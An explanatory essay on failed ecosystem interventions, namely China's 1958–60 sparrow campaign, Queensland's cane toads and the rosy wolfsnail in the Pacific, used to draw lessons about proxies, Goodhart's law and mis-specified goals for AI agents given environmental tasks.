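# What failed ecosystem interventions teach about giving AI agents environmental goals

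## Ecosystem interventions, optimizers and delegated goals

An ecosystem intervention is a deliberate change to the living things in a place to get a result people want. Governments and farmers have released predators to eat crop pests, killed animals they blamed for lost grain, and stocked lakes with small creatures to fatten the fish. Some of these interventions worked, but others caused damage that nobody had accounted for, and in some places native species disappeared permanently.

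This history is relevant to the newer question of what happens when people give an environmental goal to an AI agent, an AI system that acts over many steps to reach a goal. Someone who tells an agent to "look after this lake" is asking it to do what fisheries departments and pest boards have attempted for over a century. Those bodies recorded what they wanted, what they expected and what happened.

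### How one species affects another

The simplest link between two species is that one eats the other, and ecologists join these links into a food web. When a predator becomes scarce, its prey usually multiplies, and whatever the prey eats then declines. Fear of predators also has indirect effects. Leaf beetles that sense a predatory bug nearby move less and lay fewer eggs, so the willow they feed on suffers less damage even before the bug has eaten anything. *Susceptibility to Predation Affects Trait-Mediated Indirect Interactions by Reversing Interspecific Competition* recounts that ecologists once thought all indirect effects worked through changes in numbers.

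Off the coast of western Alaska, killer whales eat sea otters, otters eat sea urchins, and urchins graze on kelp, a large seaweed whose underwater forests shelter fish. During the 1990s, according to a news report from UC Santa Cruz, otter numbers fell by about 25 percent a year across large areas but held steady in waters that killer whales could not reach. Where otters had disappeared, urchins multiplied and kelp thinned to about a twelfth of its former density.

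A trophic cascade is a chain of effects through a food web that follows when one species rises or falls. Neighbouring levels move in opposite directions, so in a chain of three, fewer top predators means more grazers and fewer plants. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the number of links. For example, killer whales harm kelp by eating the otters that protect it. If a manager overlooks one link, an intervention meant to increase a population can reduce it instead.

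The size of a cascade's effect is harder to predict than its direction. *Understanding patterns and processes in models of trophic cascades* explains that the effect often weakens at each step down the chain, and *Warming increases trophic cascade strength in an aquatic food chain* says its strength varies with factors including body size, habitat, food web length and climate. Sometimes the lower levels barely change. At northern Knight Island, in a part of Alaska's Prince William Sound that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill hit hard, otter numbers fell by at least half. Years later, the urchins there were larger, but apart from some scattered clusters they were no denser than in an area with about ten times as many otters, and the kelp had not changed. In the Aleutian Islands, where the kelp did collapse, otter numbers fell by about 90 percent, which may partly explain the difference.

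### Biological control

Biological control means releasing a living organism to reduce a pest or weed, though many ecologists use the term more broadly. *When is it biological control?* (Stenberg, Sundh and colleagues, 2021) also includes the work of enemies that already live in the area, with or without human help. Among deliberate releases, it distinguishes augmentative control, where the released animals are meant to act for a while, from classical control, where they are meant to settle permanently. The classical method is attractive because a population that feeds and breeds by itself costs nothing to maintain, but it is also dangerous because such a population is hard to remove.

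Over about 130 years, people have used roughly 2,000 exotic insect species against 165 insect pests in 196 countries or islands, according to *Insect Pest Control from Chemical to Biotechnological Approach*. The few notorious failures are not enough on their own to estimate the failure rate across so many cases.

The released species is the control organism. A non-target species is any species that the intervention affects but does not target, such as a native snail that a predator eats along with the pest snail. The risk to non-target species depends heavily on host specificity, which is how narrowly a control organism limits its attacks to its target species.

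### Optimizers, objectives and proxies

An optimizer is any system, human or machine, that searches for the actions that score best on a given objective. The objective is what somebody has told it to achieve, stated as a target or a score. The definition deliberately takes in ministries as well as software. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats an agent in the same broad way, as anything that perceives and acts, and applies the concept to corporations and nations along with robots and thermostats. (Russell's own purpose is to criticise the practice of giving machines fixed objectives.)

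In the historical cases, the optimizer was a government or an agency, and the organism was its instrument. Officials chose the objective, picked the animal and ordered the release. A toad in a cane field eats what it can catch and has no stake in the sugar harvest, though popular retellings tend to blame the toad or the snail. An AI agent with an environmental goal would have the officials' role, deciding which species to move, which to kill and how high to keep the water.

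Officials rarely directly observe what they want to achieve, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, they might count dead sparrows because the amount of grain saved from birds is hard to measure. Pursuing either the goal or the proxy will also have side effects, which are changes that are not part of the objective. Side effects can be good. If an agency sets out only to protect otters and the kelp recovers, the extra fish in the kelp are also a side effect.

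Proxies tend to fail when they are used as targets, a pattern called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Around 1970, while studying the demand for money at the Bank of England, Goodhart found what looked like a stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its controls on credit, but the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure that failed worst was usually the one the central bank had chosen to guide its policy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reference entry in Goodhart's own voice, describes the remark as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. The familiar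 wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's explanation was about how people respond to targets. Banks and firms change their behaviour once a target gives them a reason to, and the authority that set the target wants to report success, so it may ignore others gaming the number. Any agency that counts dead pests has the same incentive to report success. Beetles, however, do not know about the target and cannot change their behaviour in response to it, so applying the law to ecology requires further argument.

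*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, describes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the intended goal. Two of them can occur without anyone gaming the proxy. In the first, the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly, so choosing basketball players by height alone will select some tall people who play badly. In the second, hard optimization pushes the world outside the range where the proxy and the goal went together. For example, thinning a herd of grazing animals may help the plants, and every survey may confirm it, but surveys of places that still had grazers are weak evidence about a place with none. *Embedded Agency* describes this second mechanism as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

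A small piece of mathematics shows when a proxy merely disappoints and when it does harm. Give each possible action a true worth *G* and a measured score *M*, with

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *ξ* is the gap between the two. The optimizer sees only *M* and takes the action with the highest score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out the consequences for different kinds of gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, in which enormous values almost never occur, the law holds only very weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, freak gaps dominate the top of the ranking, and among the highest-scoring actions a better score goes with a *worse* result. The mathematics cannot tell a manager which kind of gap a particular lake has. But a released animal that breeds and spreads for decades is a plausible source of very large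 ones, and a trial in a few fenced plots would be unlikely to reveal them.

### Wrong goal and wrong model

Interventions go wrong because the objective left out something that mattered (a wrong goal) or because the manager mispredicted what an action would do (a wrong model). These two causes are easy to confuse.

An intervention can fail because its goal is wrong, even if its forecasts are right. Suppose an agency wants the largest possible catch from a lake and stocks it with a big predatory fish. The catch rises and the native frogs vanish, both as forecast. The agency accepted the loss of the frogs because its objective didn't include them.

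An intervention can fail because the agency's model of the ecosystem is wrong. For example, an agency wants to save both a crop and the local butterflies, so it releases a wasp that it believes will attack only the pest moth, but the wasp attacks the butterflies too.

One way to tell a faulty goal from a faulty model is to imagine that the agency had a perfect forecast. The goal was at fault if the agency would still have gone ahead, and the model was at fault if it would have stopped. The distinction matters because field trials and better ecology can repair a model but will not make an agency care about frogs. Russell describes a similar split in AI research, where from the 1980s the field accepted that a machine could be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly.

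Real cases often involve both a wrong model and a faulty goal, and the faulty goal can cause the wrong model. An agency with no interest in frogs has little reason to survey them, so it will not have a forecast of how an intervention will affect them. Its officials can later say truthfully that they did not know about the harm, but they did not know because the agency's goal left frogs out.

### Why stewardship is hard to state

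The order "Reduce this beetle" is easy to check by counting the beetles before and after releasing the control organism. Even if the order is foolish, its supporters and critics can agree on whether the beetles declined. "Look after this lake" is a stewardship goal, a broad and open-ended instruction to keep an ecosystem in good condition, and there is no comparable count to show whether it has been met.

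Sea otters again show the difficulty, this time in British Columbia. The international fur trade wiped them out along that coast nearly 200 years ago, and they have since returned under legal protection. Gregr, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading social-ecological costs and benefits triggered by a recovering keystone predator*, modelled what the otters' presence is worth each year:

| Effect of sea otters | Modelled change per year |
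|---|---|
| Ecotourism | +$42.0 million |
| Finfish | +$9.4 million |
| Carbon storage | +$2.2 million |
| Shellfish and other invertebrate fisheries | −$7.3 million |

The model also predicted 37 percent more living matter across the ecosystem. If the gains materialise, they will be about seven times the losses, and an optimizer working from the total would favour having otters everywhere.

Most of the people who bear the losses from the sea otters' return do not share in the gains. *Disrupting and diversifying the values, voices and governance principles that shape biodiversity* (Salomon, Okamoto and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that includes hereditary leaders of coastal First Nations, calls the return a remarkable conservation success and also a policy failure. Certain shellfish have become so scarce along some stretches of shore that Indigenous communities can no longer harvest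 them locally. Canada's constitution protects their right to that harvest, but Canadian law forbids them to hunt the otters or even scare them off. The paper argues that jobs in tourism and fishing do not make up for the lost food. Edward Gregr, who led the modelling, concedes part of this in *Sea otters how welcome should a recovering top predator be*, acknowledging that some of the costs and benefits are hard to express in money.

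Choosing a different measure would not solve the problem. Total living matter could rise while the abalone that people eat died out. A goal of restoring the coast to its earlier state would still require somebody to choose which state. People hunted otters there for at least 12,000 years, and archaeological evidence suggests that otters were rare or absent for long periods where people gathered shellfish. Restoration could therefore mean having otters along the whole coast or returning to the older patchwork of kelp beds and shellfish grounds.

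Delayed effects make these problems worse. The shellfish losses built up over decades, mostly under water, so a manager who judged the policy by its first few years might have noticed little besides the increase in otters.

The authorities do not share one objective either. Canada lists the northern abalone as endangered and the sea otter, which eats it, as a species of special concern, and manages the two separately. Even if better data settled how many abalone an otter eats, it would not settle how many a community should give up. Russell counts the general form of this problem among the open questions for AI research: how a machine should act when its choices affect several people with different interests.

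### Questions for each case

A verdict of "success" or "failure" hides most of what is useful in an intervention's history. Five questions get at more of it.

- What was the objective? The answer should be in the terms the agency used at the time, along with whatever proxy it counted.
- What did the objective omit? An omission that officials knew about points to a wrong goal, and a surprise they would have wanted to avoid points to a wrong model.
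- Who warned against it? If somebody described the harm in advance and the agency went ahead, more research alone would probably not have prevented it.
- Could anyone undo it? A government can close a hunting season with a signature. It cannot do the same with an animal that has spread across a continent.
- What stopped the harm? It may have been a rule, a change of policy or an expensive repair, and in some cases nothing has stopped it yet.

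## China's campaign against sparrows, 1958 to 1960

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to rid the country of sparrows because they eat grain. Within two years people had killed perhaps two billion of them, insects were stripping fields and street trees, and China was in what most historians regard as the largest famine in human history. The campaign did the opposite of biological control by removing a predator that was already eating crop pests.

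### How sparrows joined the list

A national health campaign that began in 1952 had targeted flies, rats, fleas, lice and mosquitoes, which carry disease. Sparrows became a target three years later, through farm policy. *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動* (耿, 2023), Geng Jin's history of sparrow killing around the world, dates the change to November 1955, when China's leader, Mao Zedong, agreed seventeen articles on agriculture with provincial party secretaries. One article set grain targets for 1967, from about three tonnes per hectare in the north to six in the south. Another called for eliminating most rats, sparrows, flies and mosquitoes within seven years, and left the question of crows for further study.

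Farmers had told Mao that sparrows were eating their crops, and local officials complained too. In 1954, officials around Changsha who were trying to introduce a second rice crop each year wrote to scientists that sparrows had damaged 35 percent of the ears in the early crop. Geng (耿) accepts that the birds did real harm but thinks such complaints exaggerated it. In January 1956 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, reported a laboratory estimate that one sparrow eats about three litres of grain a year, which did not account for any benefit sparrows brought to the harvest.

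Biologists knew that sparrows also did some good, but they disagreed about how much. Zheng Zuoxin, a prominent ornithologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in the same newspaper that sparrows catch insects while raising their young, but that over a whole year they do far more harm than good. He also accepted that people could spare the sparrows in cities and forests.

Zhu Xi, another biologist at the Academy, opposed the plan. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of the campaign, reports that Zhu said Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered pest outbreaks and had to import replacements. Zhu also pointed to cities in the United States and Australia that had brought in sparrows to control insects, and told Mao that more research was needed before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than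 good.

The evidence from abroad was more mixed than these examples suggest. Americans imported sparrows from the 1850s to eat caterpillars, and Boston put up a monument to them. But the birds multiplied, drove out native species and ate grain. In 1889 the US Department of Agriculture, whose investigators had examined the contents of sparrows' stomachs, recommended exterminating the birds. Someone reading this evidence in 1956 could reasonably have been unsure whether Chinese farmers would be better off with fewer sparrows. That uncertainty was a good reason to do the research Zhu wanted before trying to kill every sparrow in the country.

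### The killing and the reversal

Mao went ahead with the Four Pests Campaign, which began in late 1957 along with the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and industrial output quickly through collective labour. Local governments concentrated on sparrows because they were the easiest of the four pests to attack. People pulled down nests, smashed eggs, killed chicks and shot at adults with slingshots. They also banged pots and pans to keep the birds from landing, until the birds fell from exhaustion. In Beijing, some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy, which refused to let the crowds in. The crowds drummed outside for two days, and the Poles had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

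More than 2,000 scientists and staff of the Academy took part, and Zheng directed some of the chasing. In Shanghai, the organisers of a one-day hunt in April 1958 announced that it had yielded 251,624 birds and eggs and 110,621 nests. Such exact numbers deserve suspicion. The usual national figure of about two billion birds rests on reports from local officials who had political reasons to exaggerate. Researchers treat it with considerable scepticism, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), a summary of an interview with the study's co-author Shaoda Wang. The count was a proxy for grain saved, but it was unreliable even as a count of dead sparrows. Still, few people dispute that sparrows had nearly vanished from much of the country by 1960.

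In 1959 serious insect outbreaks hit the countryside, and in many large cities insects ate the trees bare. Scientists renewed their objections. On 27 November the Academy's party secretary, Zhang Jingfu, sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat and what foreign research had found. According to Geng's (耿) summary of the report, scientists in China and abroad still disagreed about whether sparrows did more harm than good. Most thought the balance varied with place and season, and that sparrows did the most damage at harvest time.

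The reversal then took less than five months. Two days after the date on the report, Mao ordered copies for a party conference in Hangzhou. The Academy held two meetings on sparrows and set up a research group. In March 1960 Mao told officials to stop killing sparrows and to list bedbugs as pests instead, and the national legislature adopted the change in April.

Restoring the sparrow population was harder than removing sparrows from the list of pests. Many accounts say China imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues found no formal record of the purchase. In their data, rice and wheat harvests in the counties best suited to sparrows did not return to normal until about 1964 or 1965.

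### Grain eaters that raise their young on insects

Sparrows live mostly on grain and other farm produce in winter, but they eat many more insects in spring and summer. Insects make up as much as 70 to 80 percent of the diet of fledglings. A pair usually raises two broods a year, most often from five or six eggs each, so killing a pair in early spring meant perhaps ten fewer chicks eating insects that summer. These insects include locusts, rice borers and planthoppers, all of which damage crops.

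Sparrows therefore both reduce the harvest and protect it. They eat grain, but they also take part in a short trophic cascade in which fewer sparrows means more insects and less grain. The grain they eat is an obvious loss because the birds arrive in flocks when the crop is ripe. Their protection is harder to notice because it happens months earlier and people can't see the damage it prevents.

An invented example shows how the number of birds killed can climb while the harvest falls. A district normally harvests 10,000 tonnes of grain and has 100,000 sparrows, each of which eats 2 kg of grain a year. The first birds to die make little difference to the insects, because the remaining sparrows catch most of what the dead ones would have eaten. As more die, the insects get further out of control. If *k* is the share of sparrows killed, suppose that the harvest changes by

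200*k* − 500*k*² tonnes,

where the first term is the grain that the dead birds would have eaten and the second is the extra insect damage.

| Sparrows killed | Grain saved per dead bird | Insect damage per dead bird | Change in harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 kg | 1 kg | +20 tonnes |
| 40,000 | 2 kg | 2 kg | 0 |
| 60,000 | 2 kg | 3 kg | −60 tonnes |
| 80,000 | 2 kg | 4 kg | −160 tonnes |
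| 100,000 | 2 kg | 5 kg | −300 tonnes |

An official who counts dead sparrows sees progress in every row. Multiplying that count by the newspaper's estimate of 2 kg per bird, the official would report 200 tonnes saved in the year when the district lost 300. A cautious trial might not have exposed the mistake either. If the district had killed 20,000 birds and stopped to check, it would have found a real gain and a seeming reason to continue. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem, in which a proxy works until somebody optimizes hard for it.

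### Measuring the damage

Historians had long suspected that the campaign worsened the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. The campaign's effect was hard to measure because so much else went wrong in those years. To estimate it, Frank and colleagues compared counties where many sparrows probably lived with counties where few did.

Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so the economists estimated where they had lived. They used modern birdwatchers' sightings to work out which combinations of soil, altitude, temperature and rainfall suit sparrows, then scored each county's suitability. Because officials at the time inflated harvest figures, the study instead uses figures from county gazetteers, local histories published decades later, when nobody had a target to meet. The sample covers 610 rural counties, of which 421 reported rice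 and 495 reported wheat.

The method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether the two kinds of county diverged once the killing began. For county *c* in year *t*,

*Y*(*c*, *t*) = *β*(*t*) × *S*(*c*) + *φ*(*c*) + *λ*(*t*) + *ε*(*c*, *t*).

Here *Y* is the harvest and *S* is the sparrow score. *φ* accounts for permanent differences between counties, *λ* accounts for whatever affected all counties in a given year, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. *β* measures how much harvests in sparrow-friendly counties changed relative to those in other counties, compared with 1957. If the campaign damaged harvests, *β* should be near zero before 1958 and negative afterwards.

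Harvests followed that pattern. The table gives the estimates both as the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the sparrow score (a typical difference between counties) and as the gap between counties above and below the median score.

| Outcome | One standard deviation more suitable | Above-median against below-median counties |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, 1958–61 | −3,129 tonnes (−5.3%) | −8,130 tonnes |
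| Wheat, 1958–61 | −1,145 tonnes (−8.7%) | −1,460 tonnes |
| Deaths per 1,000 people, 1960 | +3.3 (+9.6%) | +13.1 (+38.9%) |

The 5.3 and 8.7 percent figures describe a difference between counties, though people often quote them as the national fall in rice and wheat. To get a national total, Frank and colleagues assumed that losses rise linearly with the sparrow score and summed the results across counties. On that basis, the loss of sparrows accounts for 19.6 percent of the grain that China lost during the famine and for 1,954,169 deaths, or about 6.5 percent of the total. The method is far less precise than the seven-digit figure suggests, and Frank and colleagues describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope.

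Sweet potatoes provided a check because they grow underground, where locusts and planthoppers do less harm. A county that lost its sparrows should have lost rice and wheat but not sweet potatoes. If farming in the sparrow-friendly counties had collapsed for other reasons, all three crops should have fallen. Sweet potato output rose more in those counties than in others, but the check has limits. Only 206 counties reported the crop, and the clear increase came in 1962 to 1965, after the famine. For 1958 to 1961, the estimated rise disappears once the analysis allows for differences in population. From 1960 the government also let farmers grow sweet potatoes on private plots and exempted the crop from state collection, which gave hungry people a strong reason to plant it regardless of insects.

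The economists also asked whether losses of this size were ecologically plausible. They used the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for a predator and its prey. With *N* pests and *P* predators,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *aNP*  and  d*P*/d*t* = *baNP* − *mP*,

where *r* is the rate at which pests multiply, *a* the rate at which predators catch them, *b* the rate at which eaten pests turn into new predators, and *m* the predators' death rate. When the pest population is steady, births and predation cancel, so *r* = *aP*. If people then kill a fifth of the predators, predation falls to 0.8*r* and pests start to grow at a rate of 0.2*r*. Growth compounds, so the pests soon do far more damage than the missing predators would have prevented on the first day.

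In 2,000 simulations that removed between 1 and 20 percent of predators, crop damage rose by up to 40 percent, and the losses estimated from the gazetteers were close to the simulated average. The simulations show that losses of this size were possible even if spiders, other birds and the insects' other natural enemies still provided some pest control. They are not separate evidence that the losses happened, because the simulated range was wide and depended on the parameter values that the economists chose.

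### What the comparison cannot separate

The Great Leap Forward began at the same time as the campaign. Farmers lost the right to leave their collectives, which gave them less reason to work hard, and workers left the fields to make steel. Farms were also short of draught animals because peasants had slaughtered many during the earlier drive to collectivise. The year term in the equation removes the effects these policies had on all counties alike, but not any extra harm they did in sparrow-friendly counties.

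Frank and colleagues controlled for steel production, cattle slaughter, communal dining and the political purge of "rightists", and still found an effect on harvests. The results also held when they accounted for how well each crop suits each county, dropped extreme values, kept only counties with complete records, and allowed for similarities between neighbouring counties. But the measures of other policies exist only for whole provinces, so they can't be used to tell whether officials in one county were more zealous than those in the next. At province level, reported sparrow killings had a correlation of 0.44 with participation in communal dining. The economists attribute that to three unusual provinces. They may be right, but this kind of overlap would make it hard to separate the effects of the two policies. Sparrow scores are also higher in northern China, and the regional check divides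 the country only into east, middle and west, so it may not account for other differences between north and south.

County records of the 1950s did not track pest outbreaks systematically, so the study has no direct data on insects and infers that they increased from the fall in harvests in places that suit sparrows. The paper also calls the dominant species the house sparrow, whereas Zheng's research on diet in the 1950s concerned the tree sparrow, a close relative. This may be only a matter of translation, but a suitability score based on the wrong species would be less accurate.

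The evidence on grain is fairly good, and better than historians had before, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. The excess in deaths is clear in 1960. When the economists pooled 1958 to 1961, they could distinguish the effect from zero if they divided counties into high and low sparrow scores, but not if they used the full range of scores. The campaign probably made the famine worse, but the estimate that it killed two million people is much less certain.

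### Quotas that assumed success

The state collected a quota of grain from each county to feed the cities and to export. In the years after the sparrow killing began, it took more from the counties with the worst harvest losses. Taking less from them could have prevented starvation on this scale, even with a poor harvest.

Frank and colleagues find that the state collected more grain from sparrow-friendly counties, relative to other counties, while harvests there fell. The state's share of their crop jumped in 1960, when the extra deaths were concentrated, and officials corrected it only in 1961. This was probably because planners expected counties that had got rid of more sparrows to have more grain to spare. That explanation is an inference, since no document in the study sets a quota on those grounds, but senior officials did hold the belief. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still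 saying that the campaign had plainly succeeded and that "crop yield has been growing steadily". Collection also rose almost everywhere. On simple averages, the state's share of the crop went from 21.5 to 29.2 percent in sparrow-friendly counties and from 25.5 to 32.4 percent in the others, so most of the increase was unrelated to sparrows.

The invented district from earlier normally harvests 10,000 tonnes, gives the state 2,500 and keeps 7,500. After all the sparrows are dead, planners expect 200 extra tonnes and raise the quota to 2,700. The harvest is actually 9,700 tonnes, so the district keeps 7,000. The harvest has fallen by 3 percent, but the food left for local people has fallen by nearly 7 percent.

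The first mistake was a wrong prediction about insects. The second was treating that prediction as a result and basing the next target on it before anyone had measured the harvest. Accurate measurements would have stopped the error from spreading, but local officials reported inflated harvests, which seemed to confirm that the policy was working. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows alone would have caused all the deaths they attribute to it if the quotas had been more flexible.

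### Would a better-worded objective have helped?

Replacing "eliminate sparrows" with "protect the grain harvest" would have led to the same order, because the government already wanted grain and Mao believed that killing sparrows was a way to get it. By the test of imagining a perfect forecast, the failure was mainly a wrong model, since a government that knew about the insects would have stopped the killing, as it did in 1960. Geng (耿) argues that the killing ended because it threatened grain production, not because of the biologists' objections or any concern for ecology. Even afterwards, officials had instructions to kill sparrows that got into granaries.

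According to Zhang's 1959 report, some scientists preferred to speak of eliminating sparrow *damage* rather than sparrows. This wording would have made a practical difference, because people can reduce the damage without killing the birds, for example by guarding fields at harvest and sealing grain stores. It would also have given local officials a reason to leave city sparrows alone, since those birds were nowhere near a crop. But better wording would have helped only where officials followed it. According to the same report, many biologists thought the 1957 revision of the agricultural plan was reasonable, but some cities had not carried it out properly.

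Rewarding officials for harvests instead of dead birds would not have been enough either. Officials already had harvest targets during the Great Leap Forward, and they met them by reporting false figures.

The further research Zhu requested would have addressed the actual mistake. A few counties could have killed their sparrows while similar counties kept theirs, with people outside the chain of command measuring insects and grain over several seasons. As the invented district shows, the trial would have had to include near-total killing in some places, because that was the policy under consideration. The leadership had already accepted the idea of studying a species first in 1955, when it put off a decision on crows until somebody had studied them.

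## Cane toads in Australia and the rosy wolfsnail in the Pacific

In Queensland in 1935, and on Pacific islands from the 1950s, people introduced new predators, whereas China's campaign had removed one. Sugar growers wanted the cane toad to eat the beetles ruining their crop, and farm agencies wanted the rosy wolfsnail to eat the giant African snail. Both are generalist predators, meaning they eat many kinds of prey, and before releasing them, nobody tested what else they would attack.

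### Toads on the ground, beetles in the trees

White grubs, the larvae of several native beetles, eat the roots of sugar cane and kill the plant. By 1935, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, entomologists at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had worked on the problem for about 25 years. They had tried insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and different ways of farming, but the methods that showed promise cost too much or were hard to obtain.

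Toads seemed to have solved the beetle problem elsewhere. At a sugar congress in Puerto Rico in 1932, Raquel Dexter reported that toads there lived largely on the local cane beetles. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist who chaired the session, took about 150 of the toads home to Hawaii. *Introducing the cane toad*, in the Queensland Historical Atlas, describes how Pemberton and the Bureau's Reginald Mungomery drove around Honolulu one night in June 1935 and caught 102 toads on suburban lawns. Of these, 101 survived the voyage to Gordonvale in northern Queensland. They laid eggs within days, and on 19 August, 58 days after the adults arrived, Mungomery and a colleague released 2,400 young.

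The Bureau had tested its earlier methods cautiously, but there is no sign that it checked whether toads ate Queensland's beetles. Queensland's beetles were different species from those in Puerto Rico and Hawaii, and they behaved differently. *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012) reproduces a 1935 newspaper article that explains the problem. The Puerto Rican beetle feeds in trees at night and returns to the soil each morning, so it passes the toads twice a day. Queensland's greyback beetle leaves the soil, stays in the trees for about 14 days and then comes down to lay its eggs. Over those 14 days, toads would get about 28 chances to catch a Puerto Rican beetle and two to catch a greyback.

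The article concluded that only further observation after the toad had "established itself in numbers" could settle the matter, by which time nobody would be able to act on the answer.

Entomologists were confident because an Argentinian moth they released in 1926 had recently cleared huge stands of prickly pear, an introduced cactus. But the moth's caterpillars eat cactus, whereas a toad eats almost any small animal it can swallow. The toad's supporters considered side effects only narrowly. They reasoned that a toad feeding at night would spare useful insects, which are mostly active by day.

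### Froggatt's warning and the ban on releases

In September 1935, Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, heard from Pemberton about the release. Froggatt pointed out that the toad had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred in every season, and warned that it could become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". In response, the federal health department banned further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December, but cane growers were already protesting against the ban by 29 November. The Bureau and the growers lobbied Queensland's premier and agriculture minister, who pressed the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. Lyons overruled the department, and releases resumed in September 1936. Downie (2023) puts the number of young toads released at 62,000.

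Froggatt was the only opponent to go public. *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, an article in The Conversation by a historian of the toad, lists the national science council, the sugar industry and both governments among the project's backers. Other scientists called Froggatt's views "decidedly pessimistic" and said he had "an incurable bias". The historian blames this consensus for shutting down questions that the Bureau's research could have answered.

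Nobody in the debate, including Froggatt, foresaw that the toads would do the most harm by poisoning the animals that ate them. His warning was still a good one because it rested on features of the toad that anyone could check. But keeping the ban might not have been enough, because thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail when the department acted.

### Effects on sugar and on native predators

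Nobody analysed the toads' effect on the sugar crop until Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. They suggest that the toads may even have helped the beetles, by eating ants and poisoning lizards that prey on them. Rodents that eat the crop may also have increased, because they can eat toads safely. These explanations are tentative, but it is clear enough that growers did not get the benefit they expected.

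Most Australian predators evolved without toads. The toad's poison acts on the heart, and an animal that bites an adult toad can die within minutes. Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, typically fall by more than 90 percent after toads arrive. Northern quolls, which are small marsupial hunters, and some snakes have also declined sharply. Freshwater crocodile numbers fell by 65 to 77 percent in several rivers but held steady in others, especially where crocodiles rarely hunt on land.

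Surveys can miss even losses this large. On the Daly River, daytime counts early in the dry season showed no effect on crocodiles, but night counts later in the season showed a 64 percent decline. The toads had mostly killed small crocodiles, which observers seldom see by day.

In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) surveyed two species of monitor lizard at 45 sites to find out which predators recover after toads arrive. Some sites had no toads yet, and others had had them for up to 80 years. One observer searched each site three times a day for five days, with cameras set up at eight baits. Yellow-spotted monitors, from the tropical north, were scarce wherever toads had arrived and had not recovered at most sites. Lace monitors, from the east coast forests, were about as common with toads as without them.

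Diet and habitat probably explain the difference. Lace monitors climb trees and forage away from water, and they still have plenty of small mammals to eat. Yellow-spotted monitors hunt along the shrinking pools where toads gather in the dry season. Small mammals have nearly vanished from that region, probably because of cats, farming and changed fire patterns. The few places where yellow-spotted monitors remain common tend to have other food, such as turtle eggs or fish from a farm. Because the survey compared different places at one time, it cannot fully separate the toads' effect from these other changes. The training trials described below give better evidence that toads cause the collapse, since lizards that learn to avoid toads survive.

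The Bureau's model was wrong, because the toads did nothing for sugar, and with a perfect forecast the Bureau would have kept them out. But its objective also left out wildlife. In 1947 the Bureau's director, Arthur Bell, still listed the toads' effect on snakes among their virtues, saying they had killed vast numbers of snakes, generally when the snakes ate them. The first survey of the toads' effect on native animals appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release.

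### The rosy wolfsnail and the island tree snails

The giant African snail, a large crop pest, established itself in Hawaii in 1936. From 1947, American scientists, Hawaii's agriculture board and the sugar planters' association looked for predators that would eat it. *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* reports that 17 species of predatory snail were released there and at least three settled. One was the rosy wolfsnail, which arrived in the 1950s. It was later introduced to French Polynesia for the same purpose, reaching Tahiti in 1974 and neighbouring Moorea in 1977. Biologists now think the name covers several species, and at least two of them reached French Polynesia, so the agencies did not know exactly what they were releasing.

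Wolfsnails hunt by following slime trails, on the ground and several metres up trees. The trees of these islands were home to *Partula*, small snails that had become famous in genetics because they varied so much from valley to valley. Most *Partula* species bear at most a few dozen live young a year. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, estimates that a wolfsnail eats 45 to 52 snails of that size a year, more than most *Partula* can produce.

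Nobody monitored either release. The damage on Moorea was noticed because the geneticists Bryan Clarke and James Murray had been studying the island's snails since 1962. By 1982, surveys found that wolfsnails had spread widely and that almost no *Partula* survived where they had spread. Clarke, Murray and Michael Johnson published the finding in 1984. In 1986, one valley in the far south still had *Partula* and no wolfsnails, but six months later its *Partula* were gone.

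Gerlach's figures from Raiatea, another of the Society Islands, show why the losses were so quick. In 1992 the island had about 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare, enough to eat at least 45,450 *Partula* a year. The highest density of *Partula* before the invasion was 36,667 per hectare, so the food would last

36,667 ÷ 45,450 ≈ 0.8 years,

or about ten months. The sum ignores births, but field surveys found that populations did disappear within about two years of contact.

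At least three quarters of the tree snail species in the Society Islands lost their wild populations. The *Partula* vanished in the order in which the wolfsnails reached each valley, which is strong evidence that the predator was responsible. People had also collected *Partula* in enormous numbers. Islanders strung the shells into necklaces, and the biologist Henry Crampton gathered 400,000 from 1906 onward. Yet in the 1960s Clarke and Murray saw no decline that they would attribute to collecting. Collectors also took mainly adults in particular places, while wolfsnails ate snails of every age and spread everywhere.

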